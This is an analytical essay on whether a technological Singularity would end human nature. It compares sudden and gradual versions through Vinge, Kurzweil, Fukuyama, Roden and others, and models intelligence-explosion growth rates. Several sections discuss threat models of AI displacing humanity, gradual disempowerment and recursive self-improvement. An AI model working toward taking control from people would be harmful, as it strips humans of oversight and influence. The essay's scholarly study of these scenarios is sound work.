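# The Singularity as the end of human nature: the sudden and gradual versions compared

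## What the claim is, and its two versions

The Singularity, or technological Singularity, is a supposed point or short period after which technology has changed the world so much that human affairs as we know them do not continue. In most accounts, people build a machine that thinks better than any person, or raise their own intelligence well past the present human range, and the resulting minds then drive further change faster than ordinary people can follow.

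Many writers add that this change will end human nature, meaning the traits typical of human beings across societies and times (exactly which traits these are is disputed). The human era, the period in which human beings are the most capable agents and shape events, would end too. The claim has two versions. In the sudden version, the end comes within days to a few years, and people living then would notice the break. In the gradual version, it takes decades or longer and happens in steps that are each too small or too welcome for anyone to recognize as an end.

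### Where the claim comes from

The idea that progress is speeding up towards some limit is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds it in the work of the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought, and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

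The word "singularity" goes back to a remark that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam attributed to his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls in one sentence a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Later writers have often printed the wording as von Neumann's, but it may well be Ulam's, since he puts the preceding remark in quotation marks and not this one. Ulam writes only that affairs "as we know them" would stop, which is a weak condition, and he mentions neither a superhuman machine nor a change in human nature.

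In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user could fairly be called superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

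Vinge's reason for expecting a break, whichever route comes first, rests on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Human beings can try things out in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at much higher speed would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. It could also set about making a still better mind, on a shorter time scale, and that mind another. This feedback loop is the intelligence explosion, a term that Vinge took from the statistician I. J. Good. A month or two after it starts, or a day or two, the world would be in what Vinge called the Post-Human era. (A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or from their technology and is no longer human.)

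Vinge did not think anyone could stop the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids the work only makes sure that someone else gets there first. He also did not think extinction was the worst possible outcome, since people could survive in the position that animals now hold under us. But he allowed that the Singularity might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware might then level off without a runaway, and people would probably look back on the result as a golden age.

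Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known popular writer on the subject, changed the claim again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects people to merge with their technology until nobody can tell human from machine. Yet he insists that the resulting world is "still human", because he defines our species by its habit of reaching past its own limits. On that definition, enhancement cannot end human nature.

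Von Neumann (if the remark was his) spoke of human affairs, Vinge of the human era and Kurzweil of human life. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues mention human nature explicitly in their opening overview to the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They describe an event or phase that will radically change civilization "and perhaps even human nature itself", though people retelling the claim can easily drop the "perhaps".

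### Several claims under one word

Max More, a philosopher and early advocate of transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits), distinguished three senses of "Singularity" in an interview, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). The first is a wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which we can say nothing useful about the future. The second is the AI Singularity, in which superintelligent machines appear immediately after machines of human ability, and people have no guaranteed place. More expects only the third, a surge, in which progress keeps accelerating and transforms the human condition "rapidly but not discontinuously", with people at different stages of the change at the same time.

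Others have divided the subject in much the same way. According to a reference page on the forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes three schools: accelerating change, to which he assigns Kurzweil; the event horizon, to which he assigns Vinge; and the intelligence explosion, to which he assigns Good. Fisher and Severini report a count of nine overlapping theories.

Some of these claims could come true without the others, which matters for judging whether the Singularity has happened. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies, one contributor splits Vinge's thesis into three parts: a near-vertical rise in progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. The contributor then asks whether, if the first two happened without the third, there would have been no Singularity or one that Vinge misdescribed. The contributor calls this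 a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past each other. Unpredictability is also hard to reconcile with any claim about human nature. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody can know that human nature will be missing from it. In the same collection, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is a wall blocking our view of the future, and thinks the view fades into fog, as it always has.

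The surge needs a closer look, because it shows that a change can be extremely fast without any break in it. Kurzweil, replying to More, gives a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Better knowledge makes for proportionally better computers, so V = aW. Computers in turn add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, so dW/dt = bV. Substituting the one into the other gives dW/dt = abW, and the solution is exponential growth:

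W(t) = W₀ · e^(abt)

A quantity that grows exponentially becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. The same holds if the growth rate also rises exponentially, as Kurzweil believes. By his account, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by 2002. A plain exponential also has no moment at which it changes character. Kurzweil calls the point where the trend becomes visible the "knee of the curve", but its position depends on the scale of the graph.

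Whether such a curve looks like a break depends on where the observer stands. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double every few days. When they cover less than 1 percent of a lake, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. He comes home a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead, because seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128. The pads doubled at the same rate throughout. Likewise, Kurzweil grants that technological change will appear to rupture history, but adds that this is how it will look to people without enhancements.

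### Machines, or enhanced people

Vinge's four routes already mixed two quite different prospects. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, written for the London think tank Sapience Project, concludes from several years of study that all careful accounts include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. They differ on who or what becomes superintelligent. In the machine Singularity, software does, and writers who expect this usually treat it as among the greatest threats to human existence. In the enhancement Singularity, our own descendants do, by merging biology with technology and overcoming disease and ageing, and accounts of this version are usually utopian. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on people, including journalists, who mix the two up.

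People who expect enhancement also disagree about how much of the body would survive it. According to a summary on the site Eden Study, some authors think posthumans will keep a biological core. Others expect uploads, which are working copies of a person's brain that run on a computer.

These two prospects suggest two ways things could end. One is alteration, in which people change until they no longer have human nature, and the other is displacement, in which people stay as they are but no longer shape events. The enhancement Singularity is plainly alteration and the machine Singularity looks like displacement, but the match is only approximate. In the happier variants of the AI Singularity that More describes, the machines take over first and then raise people to their level by uploading them, so alteration follows displacement. Alteration can also come first, if a small enhanced group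 pulls so far ahead that it displaces everyone else.

### Speed, notice and mechanism

The sudden and gradual versions each combine answers to three independent questions: how fast the change is, whether people notice it, and whether it alters people or displaces them. The writers discussed so far combine the answers in different ways. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* puts a number on the length. Its definition requires a radical discontinuity that AI sets off and that lasts perhaps a decade at most.

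| Author | How fast | Do people notice? | Alteration or displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, by machines | Days to a month or two from the first superhuman machine | Yes, once it has begun | Displacement |
| Vinge, by amplifying human intelligence | Already under way, no length given | Mostly not in its early stages | Alteration |
| Transpolitica | At most perhaps a decade | Yes, as a radical discontinuity | Left open, though AI is the trigger |
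| Kurzweil | Decades, ever faster | As a rupture, if they have no enhancements | Alteration, with a result he calls human |
| More | Brief by historical standards | Yes, stage by stage | Alteration |
| Hanson | New kinds of mind within a century, no sharp horizon | Not addressed | Alteration, through uploads |

Takeoff is the passage from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast or "hard" takeoff might last hours, while the "soft take-off" that Hanson contrasts with Vinge's view would take about a century. The speed of takeoff doesn't determine how long we must wait for human-level AI or how quickly ordinary life changes afterwards. Another contributor to the 1998 collection, who expects "a Surge, not a Singularity", argues that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would spread gradually, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower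 people and firms. Businesses used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show. The argument applies more to physical and institutional change than to pure thought, as the contributor partly concedes, and it is weaker if there are many superintelligences or if advanced robotics is already in place when they arrive.

A slow change can be easy to see. In More's surge, people could conquer ageing well before anyone becomes superintelligent, and it is hard to see how a society could stop ageing without noticing. More also worries that the culture may rebel and halt the process, which it could do only if people saw what was happening. His version is therefore probably too slow to be sudden and too visible to be gradual in the full sense. A fast change, by contrast, might go unnoticed by most people. One of the 1998 replies suggests that if a small fraction of humanity took off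 out of view, the rest would barely be aware of it.

The gradual version requires both that the change be slow and that people fail to see it as an end. They can fail in two ways. A step may be so small that nobody registers it, or everyone may see the step and welcome it without adding it to the steps before. Among the Singularity writers, Vinge comes closest to describing this. He remarks that the amplification of human intelligence is "proceeding very naturally", and that in most cases its developers do not recognise it for what it is. In his view, each improvement in how people find and share information is in some sense a gain over natural intelligence. But he treats this as another way to reach the same runaway, so for him only the approach goes unrecognised. The best-known arguments that the change could go unrecognised to the end come from outside this group, from writers such as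 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Displacement can also be slow. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work before the Singularity, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work. If that process continued without an intelligence explosion, and reached culture and the state as well as the economy, it would amount to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that made people necessary. People could end up with the same fears and attachments we have but no say in anything important. The human era would have ended without human nature ending, so displacement, fast or slow, does not by itself make the claim about human nature true.

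## What would count as an end of human nature

The Singularity can end human nature only by altering humans. Whether the alteration could go far enough, and whether anyone could tell that it had, depends on what human nature is. Scholars disagree about that and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, they disagree most starkly about whether the expression refers to anything at all.

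### Typical traits and Factor X

Fukuyama relied on human nature to argue that history, meaning the development of political systems towards the best one, had ended with liberal democracy. He made that claim in 1992, and *Our Posthuman Future* (Fukuyama, 2002) gives human nature as one of the reasons, since utopian movements had tried to redesign people and failed, and did great harm. Communism, for example, asked people to care about the whole species as they care about their families, and Fukuyama's *Natural Rights and Human History* traces its failure to the human habit of favouring kin. But human nature is only useful as a standard while it stays the same. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Natural Right and Biotechnology*, Fukuyama admitted in 1999 that the one objection he could not answer was that science might give people power over human nature itself.

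Fukuyama defines human nature statistically, as the sum of the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species, so far as these come from genes rather than surroundings. "Typical" means close to the middle of the range, so exceptions do not count against the definition. Hardly any society is free of murder, yet Fukuyama points out that every known human group forbids random violence against its own members. Both aggression and the urge to contain it belong to our nature. On this definition, human nature would end if inherited traits changed so much that what was once typical became rare. That could happen gradually, since an average can move in small steps.

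Fukuyama also wants to base equal rights on human nature, which is hard to do with averages. He reasons that if all people deserve equal respect, something must remain when we take away everything accidental about a person, such as race, culture, talent and wealth. He calls this Factor X. *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* quotes a passage from the book in which he considers qualities such as reason, language, moral choice and consciousness, and concludes that Factor X is "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole" rather than any one of them. He holds that every member of the species has the genetic endowment to become such a whole. He thinks the emotions are at least as important to human dignity as reason, because our purposes and values come from them.

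Factor X would be gone once nobody had the full endowment. It would stop being common to everyone much earlier, as soon as some people lacked it, and that is enough to undo the argument for equal rights. Fukuyama worries mostly about this earlier point. He warns that if there is a continuum between human and nonhuman, there is also one within humanity, and that nothing will then restrain the strong.

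It is less clear whether Factor X could fade gradually. Fukuyama calls it an essence, which suggests that a being either has it or does not, but emotion, reason and sociability all come in degrees. Suppose that drugs or edited genes dulled grief, then envy, then fear. At some point people would no longer have the full range of human emotion, but Fukuyama gives no rule for deciding which loss would end Factor X. *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama* raises the same difficulty about the past with the question of whether Neanderthals would have had Factor X or some factor of their own. So Factor X could probably end gradually, and we would have no way to tell when it had ended.

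### A species without a fixed nature

Fukuyama anticipates the obvious reply in an extract from *Our Posthuman Future* on Macmillan's page for the book. A critic could argue that evolution made us what we are and will continue to change us, and that human beings have no fixed characteristics except a general ability to choose what they want to be. On this view, as on Kurzweil's definition of our species, no freely chosen enhancement could end human nature, though a drug or implant that took away the ability to choose would.

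The philosopher of biology David Hull made the biological part of this objection more exact in *On Human Nature*. Natural selection can only work on a population whose members differ, so any species that evolves by selection, including *Homo sapiens*, must vary in its genes and in the traits they produce. Hull therefore considers it very unlikely that any set of invariable traits characterises human beings. He grants that everyone alive at one moment might happen to share certain traits, but this would be largely an evolutionary accident, and an ethics based on it would rest on "historical happenstance".

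Hull's argument counts heavily against an essence such as Factor X, because it makes it unlikely that there are traits a human being must have. It does not show that human nature cannot end, because people still share traits, for whatever reason, and these can disappear. Accidental traits can also matter a great deal to the people who have them, just as the position of a coastline is an accident but matters to a town that could lose its harbour. If anything, Hull makes an end easier to imagine, since nothing about a species keeps its traits fixed. His argument also undermines the idea that such an end would be exceptional, because any species may be on its way to having different traits.

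Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, keeps the term but drops the idea of a human essence. Big Questions Online's *Is There Such a Thing as ‘Human Nature’?* quotes him defining human nature as the "properties that humans tend to possess" as a result of how their species evolved. Variation among people doesn't refute this definition, because "tend to" allows for exceptions. Most children learn a language, and a child who doesn't is no less human. The definition is also purely descriptive, and Machery does not claim that the usual traits are good or that people ought to keep them. An end of human nature in his sense would be a change in how common those traits are, and anyone who wanted to mourn or celebrate it would need a further argument. Fukuyama's definition is nearly the same, but he expects it to carry moral weight, which makes it vulnerable to Hull's remark about happenstance.

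The wording of Machery's definition affects whether human nature can end at all. "Humans" may mean whoever is alive at the time, in which case people always have the nature typical of them, however much they change. To say that human nature has ended, we have to fix a reference population, such as everyone alive today, and ask whether later people still tend to have its traits. The definition also requires that the traits result from the evolution of the species. Traits that engineers put into people would not, at least in the ordinary sense, so they could never become part of human nature. Genetic engineering would therefore only remove traits from human nature, until none were left, whereas natural selection could replace them with new ones.

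### An example with numbers

Suppose that a trait follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that its average rises by 0.2 standard deviations in each generation while the spread stays the same. (The figure is only an illustration. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would mean a rise of three points.) The overlap between two generations is the area that lies under both curves. If their averages are d standard deviations apart, it is

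overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For neighbouring generations d is 0.2, and the overlap is 2Φ(−0.1), or about 92 percent. Ten steps separate the first generation from the eleventh, so d is 2, and the overlap is 2Φ(−1), or about 32 percent.

| Generation | Shift since the first (standard deviations) | Overlap with the first | Share of people within 2 standard deviations of the first generation's average |
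|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 92% | 95% |
| 6 | 1 | 62% | 84% |
| 11 | 2 | 32% | 50% |
| 16 | 3 | 13% | 16% |
| 21 | 4 | 5% | 2% |

The last column can be used to test whether the old trait has ended. If the range within two standard deviations of the original average counts as typical, the trait ends when most people fall outside that range. This happens in the eleventh generation, 250 to 300 years after the first if a generation takes 25 to 30 years. But the choice of range can move the date by more than two centuries. The end comes in the sixth generation with one standard deviation on either side, and in the sixteenth with three. If the trait ends only when the overlap reaches zero, it never ends, because normal curves extend indefinitely in both directions. If each generation compares itself only with its parents, the overlap is always 92 percent, so the change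 could go unnoticed in this way, as Fukuyama warns it may.

A statistical account does not set an end point, so somebody has to choose one, within limits. It would be absurd to say that human nature ends in the second generation, and hard to deny that it has ended by the thirty-first, which overlaps with the first by about 0.3 percent.

Human nature also consists of many traits, and drift in several at once adds up. If four uncorrelated traits each shift by 0.2 standard deviations per generation, the distance between neighbouring generations is √4 × 0.2 = 0.4. Neighbouring generations still overlap by 84 percent, but the first and the eleventh overlap by less than 5 percent. So parents and children could remain very similar while the species changed greatly over a few centuries.

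### Whether a vague boundary means no end

Someone might object that a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is too small to turn people who have human nature into people who don't. Since the first generation has it, the second must have it too, and so must every later generation, which means human nature never ends.

This is the ancient paradox of the heap. If taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain must still be a heap. The same reasoning, applied backwards from us through our ancestors, would show that the earliest apes had human nature too, so it must contain a mistake. Philosophers disagree about where the mistake is. Some think there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, and others think there are borderline generations for which it is neither true nor false that they have human nature. On either view there can be clear cases at both ends of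 the series, which is all an end of human nature requires, although nobody could name the year in which it happened.

This helps the gradual version only up to a point, because a change can stop partway. If the average moved for five generations and then held still, the overlap with the first generation would stay at 62 percent, and it would be premature to say that anything had ended. To show that human nature is ending, one would therefore have to show both that people are changing and that the change is likely to continue until it reaches a clear case.

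A population can be a clear case of an end of human nature even if some of its members are not. Even in the eleventh generation, about 2 percent of people would score below the first generation's average. These people would have been ordinary in the first generation, and would be unusual in the eleventh only because the rest of the population had changed.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

Fukuyama, Hull and Machery discuss people's traits, while the philosopher David Roden looks at whether beings still belong to the same group. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), Roden doubts that there is a human essence to lose, because essences seem to play no part in our best scientific explanations of how species and societies arise. He also rejects the bioethicist Nicholas Agar's proposal to call enhanced people posthuman if reproductive barriers separated them from everyone else. Biologists use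 this criterion to tell sexually reproducing species apart, but it would mean much less if laboratories routinely moved genes between species, and it does not apply to machines or uploads.

Roden distinguishes between narrow humanity, the biological species, and wide humanity, the whole network in which people live, including languages, legal codes, cities and computer systems. Anything that depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it in some degree is widely human, including domestic animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. Roden defines humanity this broadly because much of what seems distinctive about us is not in the bare brain. For example, we can calculate with arbitrarily large numbers only because we have learned routines such as long division. The network has also changed our bodies. After people took up dairy farming, selection favoured adults who could digest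 milk.

Under the disconnection thesis, a descendant of this network, the wide human, is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the network because of technical alteration, or descends from a being that has. Descent includes manufacture, so AI systems and uploads count as descendants, as do children with edited genes. To leave the network, a being must be able to function and replicate outside it. AI systems could not do this when Roden wrote, because they depended on people to build and maintain them and on other human artefacts for power. A machine could be far more intelligent than any living person and still belong to the wide human if it needed people to repair it.

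Roden thinks that disconnection could happen by degrees, and slowly compared with a lifetime. Human beings have beliefs and desires that a sentence can express, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru. Roden imagines descendants of ours who share their thoughts directly, without sentences. They might become unable to take part in our society, and we in theirs, and they would then split from us as a new species splits from its parent. The split might stay incomplete if some of them kept some ability to talk with us. His boundary is therefore vague too, but it suggests a practical test of any candidate, which is whether it would carry on and reproduce if people stopped looking after it.

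After forty generations, the drifting population might have hardly any of our typical traits, but it would not be posthuman in Roden's sense if it still lived in the same network and kept its cities running. Conversely, a small group might disconnect while billions of others stay exactly as they are. Posthumans would then exist, but human nature would not have ended for the rest. Nor would a disconnection amount to displacement unless those who left also took control. Gradual disempowerment could also be completed inside the network, with machines making every important decision while still relying on human labour.

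The thesis also doesn't specify what posthumans would be like. In an earlier summary, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden used the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that posthuman lives might be closed to our understanding or beyond our values. In the later paper he leaves their nature open, because he expects a disconnection to emerge from a long process whose outcome nobody can predict from the starting conditions. His criterion is therefore more useful for recognising a disconnection under way than for forecasting one.

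### Human nature as a historical period

Calling human nature a historical period means that it has a beginning and an end, as the Bronze Age does. A modest version of this claim already follows from Hull. If the traits we share evolved, there was a time before them and there may be a time after them. Ancient DNA can help show how far they have changed in between. Vinge's human era is also a period, but he defines it by who is most capable rather than by what people are like. A more ambitious version of the claim treats all of history as the history of human beings, so that history itself would end with them.

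In *The story of humanity and the challenge of posthumanity*, the theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2018) argues that the notion of a single history, in place of many separate ones, took shape between about 1750 and 1850. This history needed a main character, and philosophers chose humanity. Condorcet believed that human faculties could go on improving for as long as the earth lasted. Kant thought that reason could develop fully only in the species as a whole. Marx and Engels held that people's consciousness changes with the material conditions of their lives, yet they still told a single story of humanity on its way to a classless society. Their example shows that people's minds can change a great deal within such a story without bringing it to an end.

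In Simon's view, posthumanity would end human nature because the human story would then have a different main character. He illustrates this with *The Transhumanist FAQ*, an introduction to transhumanism that defines the movement both as improving the human condition and as overcoming fundamental human limits. Improvement continues the old story. But a being without those limits is better than human and therefore other than human. No single narrative can cover both it and us, because nothing stays the same throughout and there is "only change without continuity". If Simon is right, Kurzweil cannot call the beings he expects "still human" just because they carry on a human habit of self-improvement.

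Simon also finds it paradoxical that the prospect of something replacing humanity has made humanity look like a single thing again, after postcolonial and feminist scholars had spent decades showing that what passed for universal humanity was often Western and male.

In *History Begins in the Future*, Simon (2018) generalizes the contrast into two ideas of history. In the older one, a single subject develops through stages while remaining itself. In the newer one, history is a series of subjects, each replacing the one before without developing from it. He calls this replacement unprecedented change.

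### Whether a break needs a sudden event

Simon argues that posthumanity is a break because one subject takes the place of another, and his argument doesn't depend on how fast this happens. Some of his wording sounds like the sudden version, as when he describes unprecedented change as "the sudden emergence of an epochal event". His strictest wording would exclude a gradual end, since it requires a subject with no past condition from which it could have developed, and gradually altered people would have developed from us. But hardly anything could meet that condition literally. Even AI systems have a past, since people build them and train them on human writing. Simon also says that "unprecedented" refers to how we perceive a change, not to a property of the change.

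Languages show that such a replacement can happen without an event. As Latin gradually became French, parents and children could always talk to each other. Yet French is a different language, and someone who knows only French cannot follow a speech by Cicero. The drifting trait can change in the same way, with each stage similar enough to the next to count as the same, but the first and last stages too different. Identity differs from similarity in this respect, because if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. So if similarity is what makes humanity one continuing subject, a series of small steps can leave us with two subjects and no moment at which one replaced the other.

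A defender of continuity could answer that humanity is one subject because of descent. All descendants of humans are human, however much they change. The gradual version would then be false as a claim about history, since humanity would have gone on developing. But descent also connects us without a gap to apes and fish, and few people regard human history as part of the history of fish. Continuity must therefore also require some degree of similarity, which can be lost gradually. Roden also sees no conflict between a discontinuity and slow change. He calls the arrival of posthumans an unprecedented discontinuity in the process that made us human, and in the same paper allows that it might take longer than a lifetime.

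A slow break is harder to recognise, however, and Simon uses the Anthropocene, the proposed age in which human beings became a geological force, to show how historians can miss one. Some scholars date it from the steam engine, about 250 years ago, others from the spread of farming five to eight thousand years ago, and others from hunters who drove animals to extinction eleven thousand years ago. The disagreement does not show that nothing began, but Simon complains that each earlier date makes the present look more like a continuation of the past, and so less urgent. Historians could treat a gradual end of human nature the same way. They could find an older practice that resembles each new step, such as spectacles before implants or matchmaking before embryo selection, and conclude that people had always done this sort of thing.

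## Theory: the argument for a sudden end

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. Good made the case for such an explosion in a few sentences, and most later arguments for a sudden end start from them.

### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines it as a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever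 make".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains why the process should repeat. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. It can design a better machine than any that people can design, and since people designed the first machine, the second can be better than the first. The second machine is then a better designer, so it can make a third that is better than any the first could make, including the second. The same reasoning applies to every later machine.

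Good's argument shows that each machine can improve on its maker, but not by how much. The gains could shrink, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on, which rises at every step but never reaches 2. The argument also sets no limit on how long each step takes, so one new machine every fifty years would be consistent with it. Finally, Good compares the machine with a single person, but companies with thousands of employees now build AI systems. A machine that outdoes every individual might still be worse at designing AI than one of those companies, at least until somebody ran thousands of copies of it.

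*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good described feedback in the development of technology, and that people, AI agents and automated tests can take part in this feedback together. The loop therefore doesn't have to run inside one program that rewrites its own code.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

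1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities to create further intelligent beings. War might stop them, as might a lack of interest or active prevention, such as a ban. Chalmers thinks the last two are the most likely reasons for the intelligence explosion not to happen.

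Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He admits that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard by 2010.

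The second premise depends on how people first produce AI, because some methods are easier to extend than others. Having children, for instance, produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately also just gives the same brain. With machine learning, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and Chalmers expects this to lead from AI to AI+.

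The third premise contains Good's loop. Chalmers fills the gap about the size of the steps with the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, it can then make a system at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The thesis only has to hold until systems reach superintelligence. If that means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 generations at 10 percent each are enough.

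Even if all three premises are true, the end need not be sudden. Forty-nine generations take almost a year if each takes a week, and almost half a century if each takes a year. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. So his argument, read strictly, supports superintelligence arriving at a speed compatible with the gradual version. A sudden end requires a further premise about timing.

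### Intelligence and speed

The mechanism usually proposed for a sudden end is the speed explosion, which Chalmers traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and human-level AI systems take over the design work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. Yudkowsky set out the series in 1996: two years, one year, six months, three months, six weeks. Even if the series never stops, the periods add up to only four years. Yudkowsky expected a Singularity by 2021. He later marked his 1996 article obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware trends.

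A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. In a pure speed explosion, machines think faster and faster but never become more intelligent than people. A mind like ours running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. In a pure intelligence explosion, each generation is more intelligent than the last but takes as long to build. Chalmers combines the two by supposing that each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent. Speed and intelligence would then both pass every finite level within four years.

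Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules out infinite speed. But human thought is probably far from the physical limits, so the series could continue long enough to matter before stopping.

### A model of the loop

One equation covers all these cases. Let A be the quality of AI systems on some scale where doubling makes sense, and suppose that the systems themselves do the work of improving AI. Then

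dA/dt = cA^k

where c sets the pace and k measures how strongly better systems speed up further improvement. The growth rate, in percent per year, is proportional to A^(k−1). If k is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's simple model of computing power and knowledge. If k is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A would become infinite at a finite date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. If k is below 1, A still grows without limit, but the growth rate keeps falling.

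The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(1−k), so each doubling takes r = 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's series has r = 0.5, so k = 2 and the growth rate is proportional to A². One factor of A comes from faster machines doing more work per year, and the other from each piece of work raising their speed by a fixed percentage.

If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

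T = D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024. With a first doubling of 12 months, they take:

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | k | Ten doublings | The tenth doubling alone | When A would become infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 2 | About 24 months | 17 hours | After 24 months |
| 0.8 times | 1.32 | 54 months | 7 weeks | After 60 months |
| The same | 1 | 120 months | 12 months | Never |
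| 1.2 times | 0.74 | 312 months | 62 months | Never |

In the first row, A takes half of the two years to double for the first time, and the last five doublings together take about three weeks. People living through it would have very little time between noticing the change and its end. In the second row, the change takes four and a half years, which is about the longest that could count as sudden. In the last row it takes 26 years, slow enough for the gradual version.

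Still, k alone does not decide between the versions, because the length of the first doubling matters as much. If the first doubling took a week, ten doublings would take only 26 weeks even if each took 1.2 times as long as the last. Showing that k is below 1 therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but not a sudden end. If the first doubling took twenty years, ten doublings would take 89 years even if each took only 0.8 times as long as the last.

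In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) considers hyperbolic growth an extraordinary assumption. He describes an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. (These figures fit the equation with k at about 1.8.) Thorstad compares this with world population, which grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. A famous 1960 model extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion. A period with k above 1 therefore does not produce an explosion unless it lasts through many doublings.

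### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break k into parts that researchers could measure. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a system of a given ability takes less computing power. Gains in efficiency affect later gains in two ways. They make further discoveries easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms.

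The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 percent. Let d be the elasticity for the direct route. For the route through AI, let p be the elasticity of research progress with respect to AI capabilities, and q that of capabilities with respect to efficiency. Then

k = d + pq

Cunningham and colleagues call growth with k above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no increase in staff or computing power. They reject Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. k can still be below 1 even if a machine does all the research, provided new ideas become hard enough to find or another input runs short.

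k is above 1 at present if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, which is about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capabilities rise with efficiency. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, they rise by about 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The third is the percentage increase in research effort from one more point on the index. It would have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for k to be above 1, but there is almost no direct evidence for its value.

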